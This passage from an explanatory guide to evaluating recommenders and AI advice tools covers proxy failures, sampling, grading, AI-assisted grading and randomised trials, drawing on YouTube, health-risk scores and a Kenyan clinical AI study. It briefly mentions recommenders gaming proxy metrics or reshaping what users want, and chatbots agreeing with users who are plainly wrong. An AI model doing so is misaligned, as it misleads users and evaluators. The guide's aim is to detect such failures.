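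More capable recommenders make this worse because they can search more options. The options also change as people who write posts learn what gets clicks and produce more of it. A recommender may also change what its users want, and their later clicks and ratings would then partly reflect its influence.

An evaluator can catch the problem by having people rate a sample of posts from the top of the ranking and another from the middle. In this example, value would jump from −1 at the very top to +1 just below. Another warning sign is a proxy that keeps rising from one version to the next while measures the engineers did not train on stay flat or get worse.

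### Confidence without knowledge

People may not know what they failed to learn from a recommender, so asking them how much it taught them may be misleading, even if it seems fairer than counting their clicks. In *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner studied this with imaginary aliens, so that no participant could know about the subject beforehand. The aliens came in eight categories and had six features, each hidden behind a grey box until the participant clicked it.

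A control group saw all categories equally often and had to uncover every feature. For other groups, an algorithm modelled on YouTube's chose the aliens it predicted would get the most clicks, and most of these participants could skip features. SciTechDaily reports 346 participants. Dolan (2025), in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*, reports 343 and says the final analysis included 200.

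People in the personalised groups looked at fewer features and saw a narrower range of aliens. They then tended to make more mistakes when sorting new aliens into categories. When an alien came from a category they had hardly seen, they were often confident in the wrong answer. According to SciTechDaily, Bahg said they were even more confident when wrong than when right.

The drop in learning is less certain than the press coverage suggests. Bahg and colleagues tried three sets of alien categories. In two of them, the personalised groups confused the categories more than the control group did, but the evidence for lower overall accuracy was weaker and often inconclusive. In the third set, the control group did just as badly. Another group chose what to study without the algorithm, and its results looked much more like the control group's. This suggests that the algorithm's choices were at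 least part of the problem.

The alien-sorting result is a good reason not to judge a learning app by asking students how well they know the subject, although sorting aliens is very different from reading the news or studying for an exam. Students could rate their knowledge higher after using the version that taught them less. A test should cover the whole subject, including the parts the recommender never showed them.

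### Spending in place of illness

A proxy can also work fairly well overall and still fail one group. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a risk score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The extra care was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the score predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

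Sicker patients generally cost more, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it understated Black patients' needs. Among patients with scores at the cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of automatically enrolled patients who were Black from 18% to 47%.

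More accurate predictions of cost would not have solved this, because cost was the wrong thing to predict. The researchers exposed the error by taking Black and white patients with the same score and comparing their number of chronic illnesses, which is a closer measure of need. That check requires the scores and medical records but not the formula. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

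### Estimating slow outcomes from early ones

Sometimes the right outcome can be measured, but only too late. The employment office wants to know who will be in work after two years, and by then it may have replaced the recommender several times. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) sets out a way to estimate long-term effects from a combination of several early outcomes.

The method needs an experiment that has recorded early outcomes, and older data on people whose early and late outcomes are both known. Call the early outcomes $S$ and the late one $Y$. The evaluator first uses the older data to estimate $h(s)$, the average late outcome among people whose early outcomes were $s$. Each person in the experiment then gets the predicted value $h(S)$, and the estimated long-term effect is

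$$\text{average } h(S) \text{ with the recommender} - \text{average } h(S) \text{ with the comparator}.$$

Suppose that in older records, 70% of people who had a job after three months were in work after two years, compared with 30% of those who didn't. In a new experiment, 50% of people have a job after three months with the recommender and 40% without it. The predicted share in work after two years is then 50% with the recommender ($0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3$) and 46% without it ($0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.3$), so the recommender seems to raise that share by four percentage points.

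Athey and colleagues tried the method on nine years of data from a job training programme in California. Employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years.

This works only if the early outcomes capture every way the recommender affects the late one. Among people with the same early outcomes, the late outcome must not depend on whether they had the recommender. The link between early and late outcomes must also be the same in the experiment as in the older data. A randomised experiment does not guarantee either condition.

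Suppose the recommender gets people into work quickly by steering them towards temporary jobs. Of people with a permanent job after three months, 80% are in work after two years, compared with 40% of people with a temporary one. Three quarters of the jobs in the older data were permanent, so 70% of people with a job after three months were in work after two years.

| | Permanent job at three months | Temporary job at three months | No job at three months | In work at two years |
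|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the recommender | 20% | 30% | 50% | 43% |
| Without it | 30% | 10% | 60% | 46% |

The recommender reduces employment after two years by three points, although the estimate was a gain of four. Adding the type of job to the early outcomes would correct the estimate in this case. If the recommender also led people into permanent jobs that suited them badly, the office would also need to measure how well the jobs suited them.

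Heart attack survivors with certain irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors used to give them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned patients whose irregular beats had responded to the drugs to receive either a drug or a placebo. Of the 755 patients who received encainide or flecainide, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo. The drugs had improved the early outcome, the irregular beats, but killed people in some other way.

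An evaluator who has to use early outcomes can at least say how wrong the assumption would need to be to change the verdict. For the job recommender, a four-point loss through routes the early outcomes missed would cancel the estimated gain. The office should also keep following the people in the experiment and, when the two years are up, compare the prediction with what happened.

### A practical set of outcomes

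Since every measure can fail, it makes sense to use several. The evaluator should still name one primary outcome before seeing any results, just as they set the weight on harm in advance, and write down exactly who will be counted, when the outcome will be measured, and which records will supply the data. The employment office might choose the share of all jobseekers in the experiment who are in work after two years. If it can't wait that long, it could use the estimate from early outcomes, including the type of job.

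The evaluator should then add perhaps three to six measures of harm. A good way to find them is to ask how the recommender could improve the primary outcome without helping people. A job recommender, for example, might steer people into jobs that pay less than their last one, end within weeks or require very long commutes. For a feed, the measures could include lost sleep and how often people say they regret the time they spent. For a chatbot, graders could check how often it agrees with a user who is plainly wrong. The evaluator should decide in advance how much worse each measure can get before somebody has to investigate or stop the launch.

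Engineers should not train the recommender on these harm measures, or use them to choose between versions, because the recommender could then score better on them without reducing the harm. This restriction has a real drawback, since a good measure of harm is also a good training target. If the engineers decide to use one, the evaluator needs a new measure to replace it.

The last item is a check on people who left. Suppose 1,000 people get a new feed and 1,000 keep the old one, and a later survey asks them to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. With the new feed, 700 people answer and average 7.0. With the old one, 900 answer and average 6.8. The new feed looks slightly better, but its average leaves out 300 people, compared with 100 for the old feed.

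If the missing people in both groups would have averaged 5, the full averages are 6.4 with the new feed and 6.62 with the old one, so the new feed is worse. The two feeds break even if the missing people average 6.1. To find out whether their average is above or below that, the evaluator can choose 100 of them at random from each group and try hard to reach them, by phone or with a payment if necessary. Their answers will be far more informative than another thousand from people who stayed.

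## Drawing a sample of recommendations and grading it

Outcomes can take months to appear, but people can start checking recommendations on the day the recommender makes them. An evaluator draws a random sample, asks graders to judge each recommendation against a written standard, and uses their grades to estimate how often the advice is bad. The grades are only a proxy for what happens to the people who get the advice.

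### Made, seen or acted on

The evaluator first has to decide which recommendations the sample should represent. Suppose a job recommender makes a million suggestions in a month, and jobseekers see 200,000 of them and apply for 10,000.

| | Suggestions | Misleading ones | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 4% |
| Seen | 200,000 | 12,000 | 6% |
| Acted on | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

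All three rates are correct. The first might be useful to engineers fixing the system, but the second and third better reflect what happens to people.

Evaluators then have to draw the sample at random from a complete list of those recommendations, called the sampling frame. If the operator's log leaves out recommendations that the operator later withdrew, the sample will miss some of the worst ones. Complaints are useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody expected, but, like the appeals against UnitedHealth's denials, they can't show how often harm occurs.

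YouTube's violative view rate shows how much the choice of population matters. Google's *Views* defines it as the share of views that go to videos that break YouTube's rules, excluding spam. A view means one person watching one video for any length of time. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google commissioned and paid for, gives an estimate of 0.18% for the first quarter of 2021.

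A random sample of videos would give a different rate from a random sample of views. For example, two platforms might each have 900 obscure videos with 10 views apiece and 100 popular ones with 1,000.

| | Harmful obscure videos | Harmful popular videos | Share of videos | Share of views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 45 | 1 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Platform B | 9 | 5 | 1.4% | 4.7% |

Platform A hosts more than three times as many harmful videos as platform B, but people on platform B are more than three times as likely to be watching one.

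Real platforms are even more lopsided. In *Web Video in Numbers* (2017), the most-viewed 0.1% of YouTube videos in the dataset had about 27% of the views. In one quarter covered by Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, YouTube removed about 9.5 million videos. Four in five had ten views or fewer, and together they had at most 24 million views. The 1.27% with more than 10,000 views each had over 1.2 billion in total, at least 50 times as many. Someone grading a random sample of removed videos would mostly look at videos that almost nobody saw.

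Views are usually the better choice for judging a recommender, but the violative view rate also counts views that came from a search or a link. An evaluator would keep only the views that began with a recommendation.

A rate per view doesn't show how the harm is spread among people. If everyone watches 100 videos a month and 0.2% of views are harmful, one person in five may have seen a single harmful video, or one in 500 may have watched only harmful ones. To tell which is true, the evaluator can draw people at random and grade several views for each. The total number of harmful views also matters, but NZ Herald reported that YouTube would not disclose how many times people had watched violating videos. At a rate of 0.18%, every billion views include 1.8 million views of such videos.

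### Sampling the risky cases more heavily

When harm is rare, graders spend nearly all their time on harmless recommendations. YouTube reduces this waste with stratified sampling. A classifier scores each video for how likely it is to break the rules. YouTube divides views into four groups by score, plus a fifth for videos with no score, and sends reviewers a random sample from every group. The riskier groups make up a larger share of the sample than they do of all views.

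Barnett tested the method on a hypothetical day with 4,000 sampled views. The last column below adds the average number of violations reviewers would find.

| Group | Share of all views | Violation rate | Views sampled | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 1.0 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 584 | 5.8 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 256 | 12.8 |
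| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 0.6 |

Reviewers would find about 24 violations in 4,000 views, or 0.6%. That is three times the true rate, because the sample contains far too many risky videos. To correct for this, the evaluator multiplies each group's rate by its share of all views and adds up the results:

$$0.80 \times 0.05\% + 0.10 \times 0.5\% + 0.05 \times 1\% + 0.01 \times 5\% + 0.04 \times 0.25\% = 0.20\%.$$

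If group $s$ makes up a share $W_s$ of all views and has a violation rate $p_s$ and a sample of $n_s$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_s W_s^2\,\frac{p_s(1-p_s)}{n_s}},$$

which comes to 0.054 percentage points here. A simple random sample would need about 6,900 views to be as precise.

A poor classifier makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as every group gets some sampling. The group rated safest by the classifier needs the most attention, because each violation that reviewers find there adds 0.038 percentage points to the estimate, nearly a fifth of the total. A single chance find can therefore look like a real rise in violations that day. If violations keep turning up in that group, the evaluator should move more of the sample there. YouTube adjusts its sample sizes daily, using the previous 90 days' results, although Barnett suggested that a shorter period might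 pick up sudden changes better.

### Grading blind and checking agreement

Graders need a written standard with examples, and the rate of harmful recommendations they find depends on what that standard counts as harmful. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, which slightly raised the violative view rate. An evaluator who changes the standard should regrade part of an older sample under the new one to tell whether the recommender got worse.

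Graders also shouldn't know which system produced a recommendation, because a grader who distrusts AI may judge the recommender's advice more harshly. The evaluator can put advice from the recommender and the comparator into the same format, remove the labels and shuffle the two together.

A second grader should judge some of the same cases without seeing the first grader's answers. Simple agreement can look impressive when harm is rare. Suppose two graders each flag 80 of 1,000 recommendations as harmful, but only 40 of these are the same. They agree on 92% of cases, mostly because both pass the easy ones. Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement that chance would produce:

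$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.853}{1 - 0.853} \approx 0.46,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e = 0.08^2 + 0.92^2$ is what two graders would reach by flagging 8% of cases at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In this example, whenever one grader flags something, the other agrees only half the time. The usual causes are a vague standard or records with too little information, and the evaluator should fix these before grading the full sample.

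Graders can also agree and be wrong. If YouTube's reviewers wrongly flagged 0.1% of acceptable views, those mistakes would make up more than half of a measured violation rate of 0.18%. Barnett thought errors were probably uncommon, because reviewers can consult colleagues and language experts and YouTube audits their decisions. But he did not assess the quality of the reviews, and the published margin of error of 0.01 percentage points accounts only for chance in which views were sampled.

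### Grading AI Consult's advice

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors grade an earlier version of AI Consult than the one in the randomised trial. Clinicians had to click a button to get advice from this version and could choose among four prompts. They used it in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations at Penda's clinics between July and September 2024.

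The researchers sampled only consultations in which clinicians chose the "comprehensive" prompt, which gave several paragraphs on diagnosis, tests and treatment, so the sample does not represent all 36,670. They drew 1,500 of these consultations at random, with each age group in proportion to its size, so the results need no weighting. They set aside 30 to train the graders and excluded one routine follow-up visit, which left 1,469. If a clinician asked for advice more than once in a visit, the graders judged only the first answer.

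Penda recruited 30 Kenyan doctors as graders and gave them half a day's training. Each then scored the 30 training records, and all came close enough to the researchers' answers to continue. A second doctor, who could not see the first one's scores, graded a random 10% of the records. The graders knew they were judging AI advice.

| What the graders found | Records |
|---|---|
| Safety concern in the clinician's notes before the advice | 547 (37%) |
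| Potentially harmful advice from AI Consult | 115 (7.8%) |
| Harmful advice that reached the final notes | 67 (25 fully, 42 partly) |
| Risk in the clinician's notes that the advice mitigated | 118 (67 fully, 51 partly) |

The 95% confidence interval for the rate of harmful advice is 6.5% to 9.3%, assuming the records are independent. But clinicians who write similar notes probably get similar advice. When choosing the sample size, the researchers assumed this clustering could double the variance, which would widen the interval to roughly 5.9% to 9.8%.

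The break-even weight is 118/67, or about 1.8. On these counts, AI Consult did more good than harm if you judge a harmful change to the notes to be less than 1.8 times as bad as a mitigated risk is good. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 1.3 to 2.4. The ratio also depends on whether partial changes count. The study's abstract says the tool "fully mitigated" the risk in all 118 cases, but the detailed results show that it did so in only 67. Counting only full changes on both sides gives 67/25, or about 2.7. Counting only full mitigations but all harmful changes gives 67/67, or 1.

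Even the 67 may include cases where the patient was no worse off than without the tool. The researchers later checked the 37 cases that graders had called major safety concerns, ten of which came from a single grader. Many were judgement calls, and in most of them the tool had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. Without AI Consult, the clinician would presumably have made the same mistake. The 118 may also be too high, because clinicians might already have been planning some of the changes that the graders credited to the tool.

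Agweyu and colleagues were worried that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the helpful advice. Part of this gap may arise because the tool endorsed mistakes clinicians had already made, rather than because clinicians were drawn to bad advice. If the tool approves a wrong prescription, the prescription stays in the notes and counts as harmful advice that the clinician followed. Helpful advice only counts as followed if the clinician changes something, and in 62% of consultations clinicians changed nothing in response to the tool. A review could separate endorsed mistakes from new ones by asking graders whether each harmful item was in the notes before the advice.

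These grades are all judgements about notes. Penda's clinical quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the patients whose advice had been harmful and found no adverse outcomes, but some patients may have become ill and gone elsewhere. There was also no group of similar consultations without the tool to compare against, which is why the later trial was necessary.

### When graders find nothing

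If a harm doesn't appear in a sample, it may still be happening. When the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding no cases in $n$ random records is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would leave at least a 5% chance of finding none satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three, and it gives an upper 95% confidence limit.

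For 1,469 records the limit is about 0.2%. A kind of harm that the Kenyan graders never saw could have occurred about 75 times in 36,670 uses, even if the sample had represented all of them. The sample alone gives no limit for the three prompts that nobody graded.

The rule is a useful check on reassuring statements about small groups. None of the 14 patients aged 60 or over received harmful advice, but the upper limit on the rate for that group is about 19%, more than twice the overall rate. (With so few records, the exact formula gives a slightly lower figure than 3/14.) An evaluator concerned about older patients would have to sample many more of them, then weight the results to match their share of all patients. Similarly, none of the 67 patients with harmful advice in their notes had a recorded injury, but the injury rate could still be about 4%, even if the follow-up missed no injuries.

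The rule also assumes that graders recognise every case of harm. If they catch only half the cases, the limit doubles to $6/n$. Even if they catch them all, they would have to read 30,000 records and find no harm to bring the limit down to one in 10,000. Some disasters are too rare to measure with any realistic sample.

### Letting a model do most of the grading

Doctors can't read 30,000 records, but a language model could grade them all for about $160 if it cost the same as AI Consult's own advice, which was about half a US cent per consultation. The model's mistakes would bias the rate, though. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a way to deal with this, called prediction-powered inference. The model grades every record, people grade a small random sample, and the difference between their grades on that sample corrects the model's overall rate.

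Say the model grades $N$ records and $f_i$ is 1 if it flags record $i$ as harmful and 0 otherwise. For a separate random sample of $n$ records from the same population, there is also a human grade, $Y_j$. The estimated harm rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - f_j).$$

Suppose the model flags 8.3% of 30,000 records, and doctors and the model both grade another 1,000:

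| | Doctors say harmful | Doctors say safe |
|---|---|---|
| Model says harmful | 70 | 10 |
| Model says safe | 5 | 915 |

The doctors flagged 7.5% of the 1,000 and the model flagged 8.0%, so the correction is −0.5 points and the estimate is 7.8%. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(Y - f)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.076}{30{,}000} + \frac{0.015}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.0042,$$

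which gives a 95% interval of about 7.0% to 8.6%. The doctors' grades alone would give 5.9% to 9.1%. The cheap grades have made the interval half as wide, which would otherwise have taken nearly 4,000 records graded by doctors.

The gain depends on how often the model agrees with people. If the model had raised 40 false alarms and missed 15 harmful records, the margin of error would be 1.5 points, hardly better than the 1.6 from the doctors alone. An even worse model could make the estimate less precise than it would be without the model.

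The most dangerous mistakes are those the grader shares with the recommender. Shared mistakes are likely if both use the same model or were trained on similar data. Suppose both miss a dangerous interaction between two drugs, and the recommender suggests the pair in 0.2% of consultations. The AI grader passes all 60 or so cases among the 30,000. The doctors would spot them, but their 1,000 records contain only two such cases on average, and have about a 14% chance of containing none. If they contain none, the correction doesn't account for this harm. The method would still be right on average over many samples, but the estimate from a single sample can miss the harm entirely.

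Having doctors check only the records that the model flagged saves money but makes the problem much worse, because they would never see the drug interaction that the model missed, however many records they graded. The human sample has to include records that the model passed. Evaluators can also add known harmful cases to the records the model grades, to test whether it flags them, and have a model from a different developer grade the same records. Doctors should look first at the records on which the two models disagree, and evaluators can use stratified sampling to send them more of these. No statistical formula will reveal a harm that the doctors also fail to recognize.

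### Sampling from outside

Most outsiders don't have the operator's log and struggle even to find a list to sample from. *TubeCensus* (2026) used a list of 106 million YouTube channels. To find out how much of YouTube the list covered, the researchers divided the channels into 17 groups by how often each one appeared in their data, drew 2,000 from each group and weighted the results. They estimated that the channels had between 4.4 and 5.3 billion videos, or about 30% to 36% of all videos on the site. Even a complete list of videos wouldn't show what YouTube recommended to anyone.

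Researchers can collect recommendations by creating test accounts, also called sock puppets. Suppose a team sets up 40 identical accounts for a fictional 14-year-old. All of them watch the same 50 sports videos, and 20 chosen at random also watch five videos about dieting. The team records the next 500 recommendations to each account. Graders who don't know which videos each account watched find harmful dieting advice in 0.4% of recommendations to the sports-only accounts and 6% of recommendations to the others. Because the team chose the 20 accounts at random, only the dieting videos or chance can explain the difference. When calculating a confidence interval for the difference, the team should use a sample size of 40 accounts, not 20,000 recommendations, because recommendations to the same account depend on each other.

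*Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Akpinar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a general version of this approach. A recommendation depends on the user's data, the data that trained the system, and the algorithm. Someone who watches only dog videos may be recommended nothing else because the algorithm keeps recommending them whatever the user does, or because the user likes dogs. An auditor can find out which by changing the user's behaviour and seeing how the recommendations change. One of the paper's measures, reachability, is the highest probability of being recommended a particular item that a user could achieve by changing a limited number of their ratings. A recommender gives a qualified jobseeker too little control if nothing she tells it makes it show her nursing jobs.

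Test accounts show how a recommender responds to scripted behavior, but not how many real people behave that way. *Evaluating recommender systems* (2023), a report that the British regulator Ofcom commissioned from the research company Pattrn, warns that test accounts can also mislead real users who interact with them.

In data donation, volunteers share their viewing history or install a browser extension that records what they see, so the recommendations are real. But volunteers differ from other users, and a browser extension usually misses what they see in phone apps. Researchers can weight the volunteers to match all users on age or time spent online, but not on whatever made them volunteer. Diaries and short surveys sent at random times are cheaper and need no access to the platform, but people can only report what they noticed.

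Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can apply for non-public data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They have been able to do so since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. Their research must address a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to minors, or the steps that platforms take against such a risk. The regulator in the country where the platform is established decides whether to approve each request. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

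A separate part of the article covers data that is already public on the platform. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to such data.

To estimate a harm rate, researchers should ask the platform for a random sample of the recommendations users saw, with the time, position and system version for each. They couldn't estimate the rate from a list of the most popular posts, though the platform could supply one more easily. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't help researchers examine a clinic's advice tool or a court's risk score.

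### Adding up 151 audits

*8%–10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad', but…* (Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) combined 151 audits from 33 studies of YouTube, search engines, Twitter, Facebook, TikTok and other services. "Bad" meant potentially harmful and covered misinformation, political radicalisation, discrimination, and content unsafe for children or for mental health. On average, 10.1% of recommendations in an audit were bad, or 8.9% without three extreme results. The median was 5.9%.

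The average is about 50 times YouTube's violative view rate, but both could be accurate. YouTube's rate is the share of all views that go to videos breaking its own rules. The audits used broader definitions of bad content, and researchers often sought it out. In 50 of the 151, they started from it. One of the extreme results, 72%, came from searching the Russian search engine Yandex for conspiracy theories, and another, 95%, from starting on videos that were already unsuitable for children.

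The average also gives every audit equal weight, regardless of how many people do what it tested. The 151 audits were not sampled from what real users see, so the average doesn't show that a typical user's next recommendation has an 8% to 10% chance of being bad.

Hilbert and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between platforms or types of risk, which they took as support for treating recommenders as one kind of product, perhaps with one regulator. They compared the risk to food safety, where inspectors tolerate defects in about 7% of samples. *Evaluating recommender systems* argues that recommenders differ so much in design that asking whether they cause harm in general has little value. The second position is more convincing, because a test with so few audits per platform could easily miss a real difference, and because the people running a platform need to know which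 design choices to change.

A share of bad recommendations doesn't show that the recommender caused harm, and Hilbert and colleagues make no claim about realised harm. Suppose 8% of a feed's recommendations are bad. The recommender has reduced users' exposure to bad content if a chronological feed would have shown them 12%, and increased it if that feed would have shown them 3%. Even if exposure rose, people may have scrolled past the bad content or already believed it. About a quarter of recommendations were good in the audits that measured this, and the share was higher when the researchers started from good content (38%) than from bad (15%). Hilbert and colleagues call this an upward spiral, but any system that gives people more of what they chose would produce the same pattern, even if it had no effect on what they did next.

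## Running a randomised comparison

Grading measures how good the advice looks, but not whether it leaves anyone better off. To find that out, an evaluator can randomly assign people to the recommender or the comparator. The evaluator should settle the whole design before the first person takes part.

### What to randomise

Feed operators usually randomise users, because they have millions and each user sees a separate feed. Randomising patients in a trial of a clinical advice tool can understate the tool's benefit, because a clinician who learns something from the tool with one patient can use it with the next. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the 2025 study of Penda's clinics, found signs of this learning. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians had begun to avoid mistakes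 before the tool could flag them. If those clinicians had also treated the control patients, the control group would have benefited too. Agweyu and colleagues therefore randomised clinicians in their trial.

| Unit | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| User | Feeds, chatbots, job recommenders | Users can influence one another |
| Professional | Advice tools for doctors or judges | Fewer units, and colleagues talk |
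| Site | Tools that change how a whole clinic or court works | Very few units, which may differ a lot from the start |
| Period | Systems that everyone at a site has to share | Effects can carry over into the next period |

A hospital that can't run two bed-scheduling systems at once, for example, could toss a coin every Monday to decide which to use that week. It would leave each Monday's outcomes out of the comparison, since they partly reflect the previous week's system.

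*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomisation to match the way people in the study affect each other. Larger units contain these effects better, although some effects, such as a feed's influence on public debate, cross any boundary an evaluator could draw. Larger units also leave fewer to randomise, so the groups are more likely to differ by chance. With 16 clinics, for example, random assignment could easily put most of the busy ones in the same group. Pairing similar clinics and tossing a coin to decide which one in each pair gets the recommender makes that less likely.

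### What the control group gets

The control group should get the comparator, which in the Kenyan trial was usual care. Clinicians in that group used the same electronic records as the others, but without AI Consult, and could look things up wherever they normally did.

People in a control group sometimes find a substitute for the tool being tested. If a fifth of control clinicians consulted an equally good chatbot on their phones, a true effect of 0.5 percentage points would appear as 0.4, and the evaluator would need about 56% more patients to detect it. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to know whether AI advice helps at all, and who therefore needs a control group without it. But a clinic deciding whether to buy a tool should compare it with what its clinicians really do, including any use of chatbots.

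The recommender should stay the same throughout the comparison. If the operator updates the model halfway, the result is an average over two systems, and the evaluator may not have enough data to judge either.

### Fixing the outcome and hiding the groups

Before the trial starts, the evaluator should choose the primary outcome and who will judge it, and should keep the judges from knowing who is in which group. This matters most when the outcome is open to opinion, as it was in the Kenya trial. Treatment failure there included coming back with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription and death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Neither they nor the patients knew which group the clinician was in, though the clinicians inevitably knew whether they had the tool. Two doctors, who also didn't know the group, then reviewed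 each reported problem separately, and a third settled any remaining disagreement.

A combined outcome like this one gives the trial more events to count, but it treats a return visit and a death as equally bad. An evaluator who uses one should also report each outcome separately, so that readers can apply their own weights.

### How many people

A comparison's power is the chance that it will find a statistically significant difference if the true effect is a particular size. Evaluators often aim for 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the failure rate is $p_0$ with the comparator and $p_1$ with the recommender, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

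$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_0 - p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, an evaluator needs

$$7.84 \times \frac{0.0196 + 0.0148}{0.005^2} \approx 10{,}800$$

patients per group. The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of patients. *Principles and Guidelines* proposes a stricter false-alarm risk of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the requirement to about 18,300.

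This formula treats patients as independent. If chance assigns clinicians, it understates the number needed, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. With $m$ patients per clinician and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes, the evaluator multiplies $n$ by the design effect,

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

With 91 patients per clinician, a correlation of only 0.01 gives a design effect of $1 + 90 \times 0.01 = 1.9$, which nearly doubles the size of the trial. Each group then needs about 20,500 patients and 225 clinicians.

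Extending the trial with the same clinicians has limited value, because $k$ clinicians can never provide more information than $k/\rho$ independent patients would, however many patients they see. For 50 clinicians and a correlation of 0.01, the limit is 5,000, less than half of the 10,800 needed. An employer with 100 clinicians therefore couldn't detect this effect with this design, however long it ran the trial. It would have to recruit other clinics, choose a more common outcome, or have each clinician alternate between working with and without the tool, which brings back the problem of learning.

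Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Assuming a design effect of 1.5, they aimed for 9,000 visits and 100 clinicians. If the tool cut failures only to 1.5%, a trial of that size had about a one in three chance of a significant result.

### Analysing people in the groups chance gave them

The comparison should include everyone who was offered the recommender, even those who didn't use it. In a hypothetical trial, 10,000 patients see clinicians who have an advice tool and 10,000 see clinicians who don't. The clinicians with the tool open it in 6,000 visits, mostly the difficult ones. Comparing only those visits with the control group would be biased against the tool, because the control group includes a smaller share of difficult cases.

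| | Patients | Treatment failures |
|---|---|---|
| Has tool, opened it | 6,000 | 150 (2.5%) |
| Has tool, did not open it | 4,000 | 20 (0.5%) |
| Has tool, all visits | 10,000 | 170 (1.7%) |
| No tool | 10,000 | 200 (2.0%) |

Patients whose clinicians opened the tool did worse than the control group (2.5% against 2.0%), but only because their cases were harder. The fair comparison, called an intention-to-treat analysis, is between everyone in the group whose clinicians had the tool and everyone in the control group (1.7% against 2.0%). It measures the effect of giving clinicians the tool, including when they ignore it, which is what the operator needs to know.

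The evaluator can also estimate the effect in the visits where clinicians opened the tool. If access to the tool made no difference in the other visits, the whole fall of 0.3 points came from the 60% of visits where clinicians opened it, so the effect in those visits was $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$ points.

The Kenyan trial counted patients in their clinician's assigned group whether or not the clinician followed the advice. But it had to leave out some visits, including 306 in which clinicians from both groups saw the same patient. A software error also briefly gave some control clinicians access to AI Consult, which led to 45 protocol violations.

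### When to stop

An evaluator who keeps checking results and stops at the first significant one is more likely to find an effect that doesn't exist. If a recommender has no effect, testing once at the 5% level gives a 5% chance of a false alarm. Testing after each fifth of the data raises that chance to about 14%, and testing after each tenth raises it to about 19%. Online A/B tests are especially prone to this because a dashboard can show the results every hour.

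One solution is to look at the results once, at the planned end. Another, which Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979, is to require much stronger evidence at early looks. With five equally spaced looks, the evaluator stops for benefit only if the difference exceeds 4.56 standard errors at the first look, then 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04 at the following looks. These thresholds keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

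Stopping a trial for harm should require less evidence than concluding that the recommender helps. If the evaluator stops whenever the recommender looks worse by 1.96 standard errors, about 7% of recommenders with no effect will fail by chance over five interim analyses. This is often acceptable, since the recommenders lost this way did nothing.

Someone also needs to review each serious event individually. In the Kenyan trial, the researchers had to report each one to an independent safety board within 48 hours of learning of it. The board also reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and at scheduled points afterwards, and could recommend suspending or ending the trial. The researchers set no rule for stopping early if the tool proved beneficial, and the trial ran to its planned size.

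### What the AI Consult trial found

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, and its main analysis covered 9,347 of them. To rate quality, a panel of doctors reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits.

| | With the tool | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
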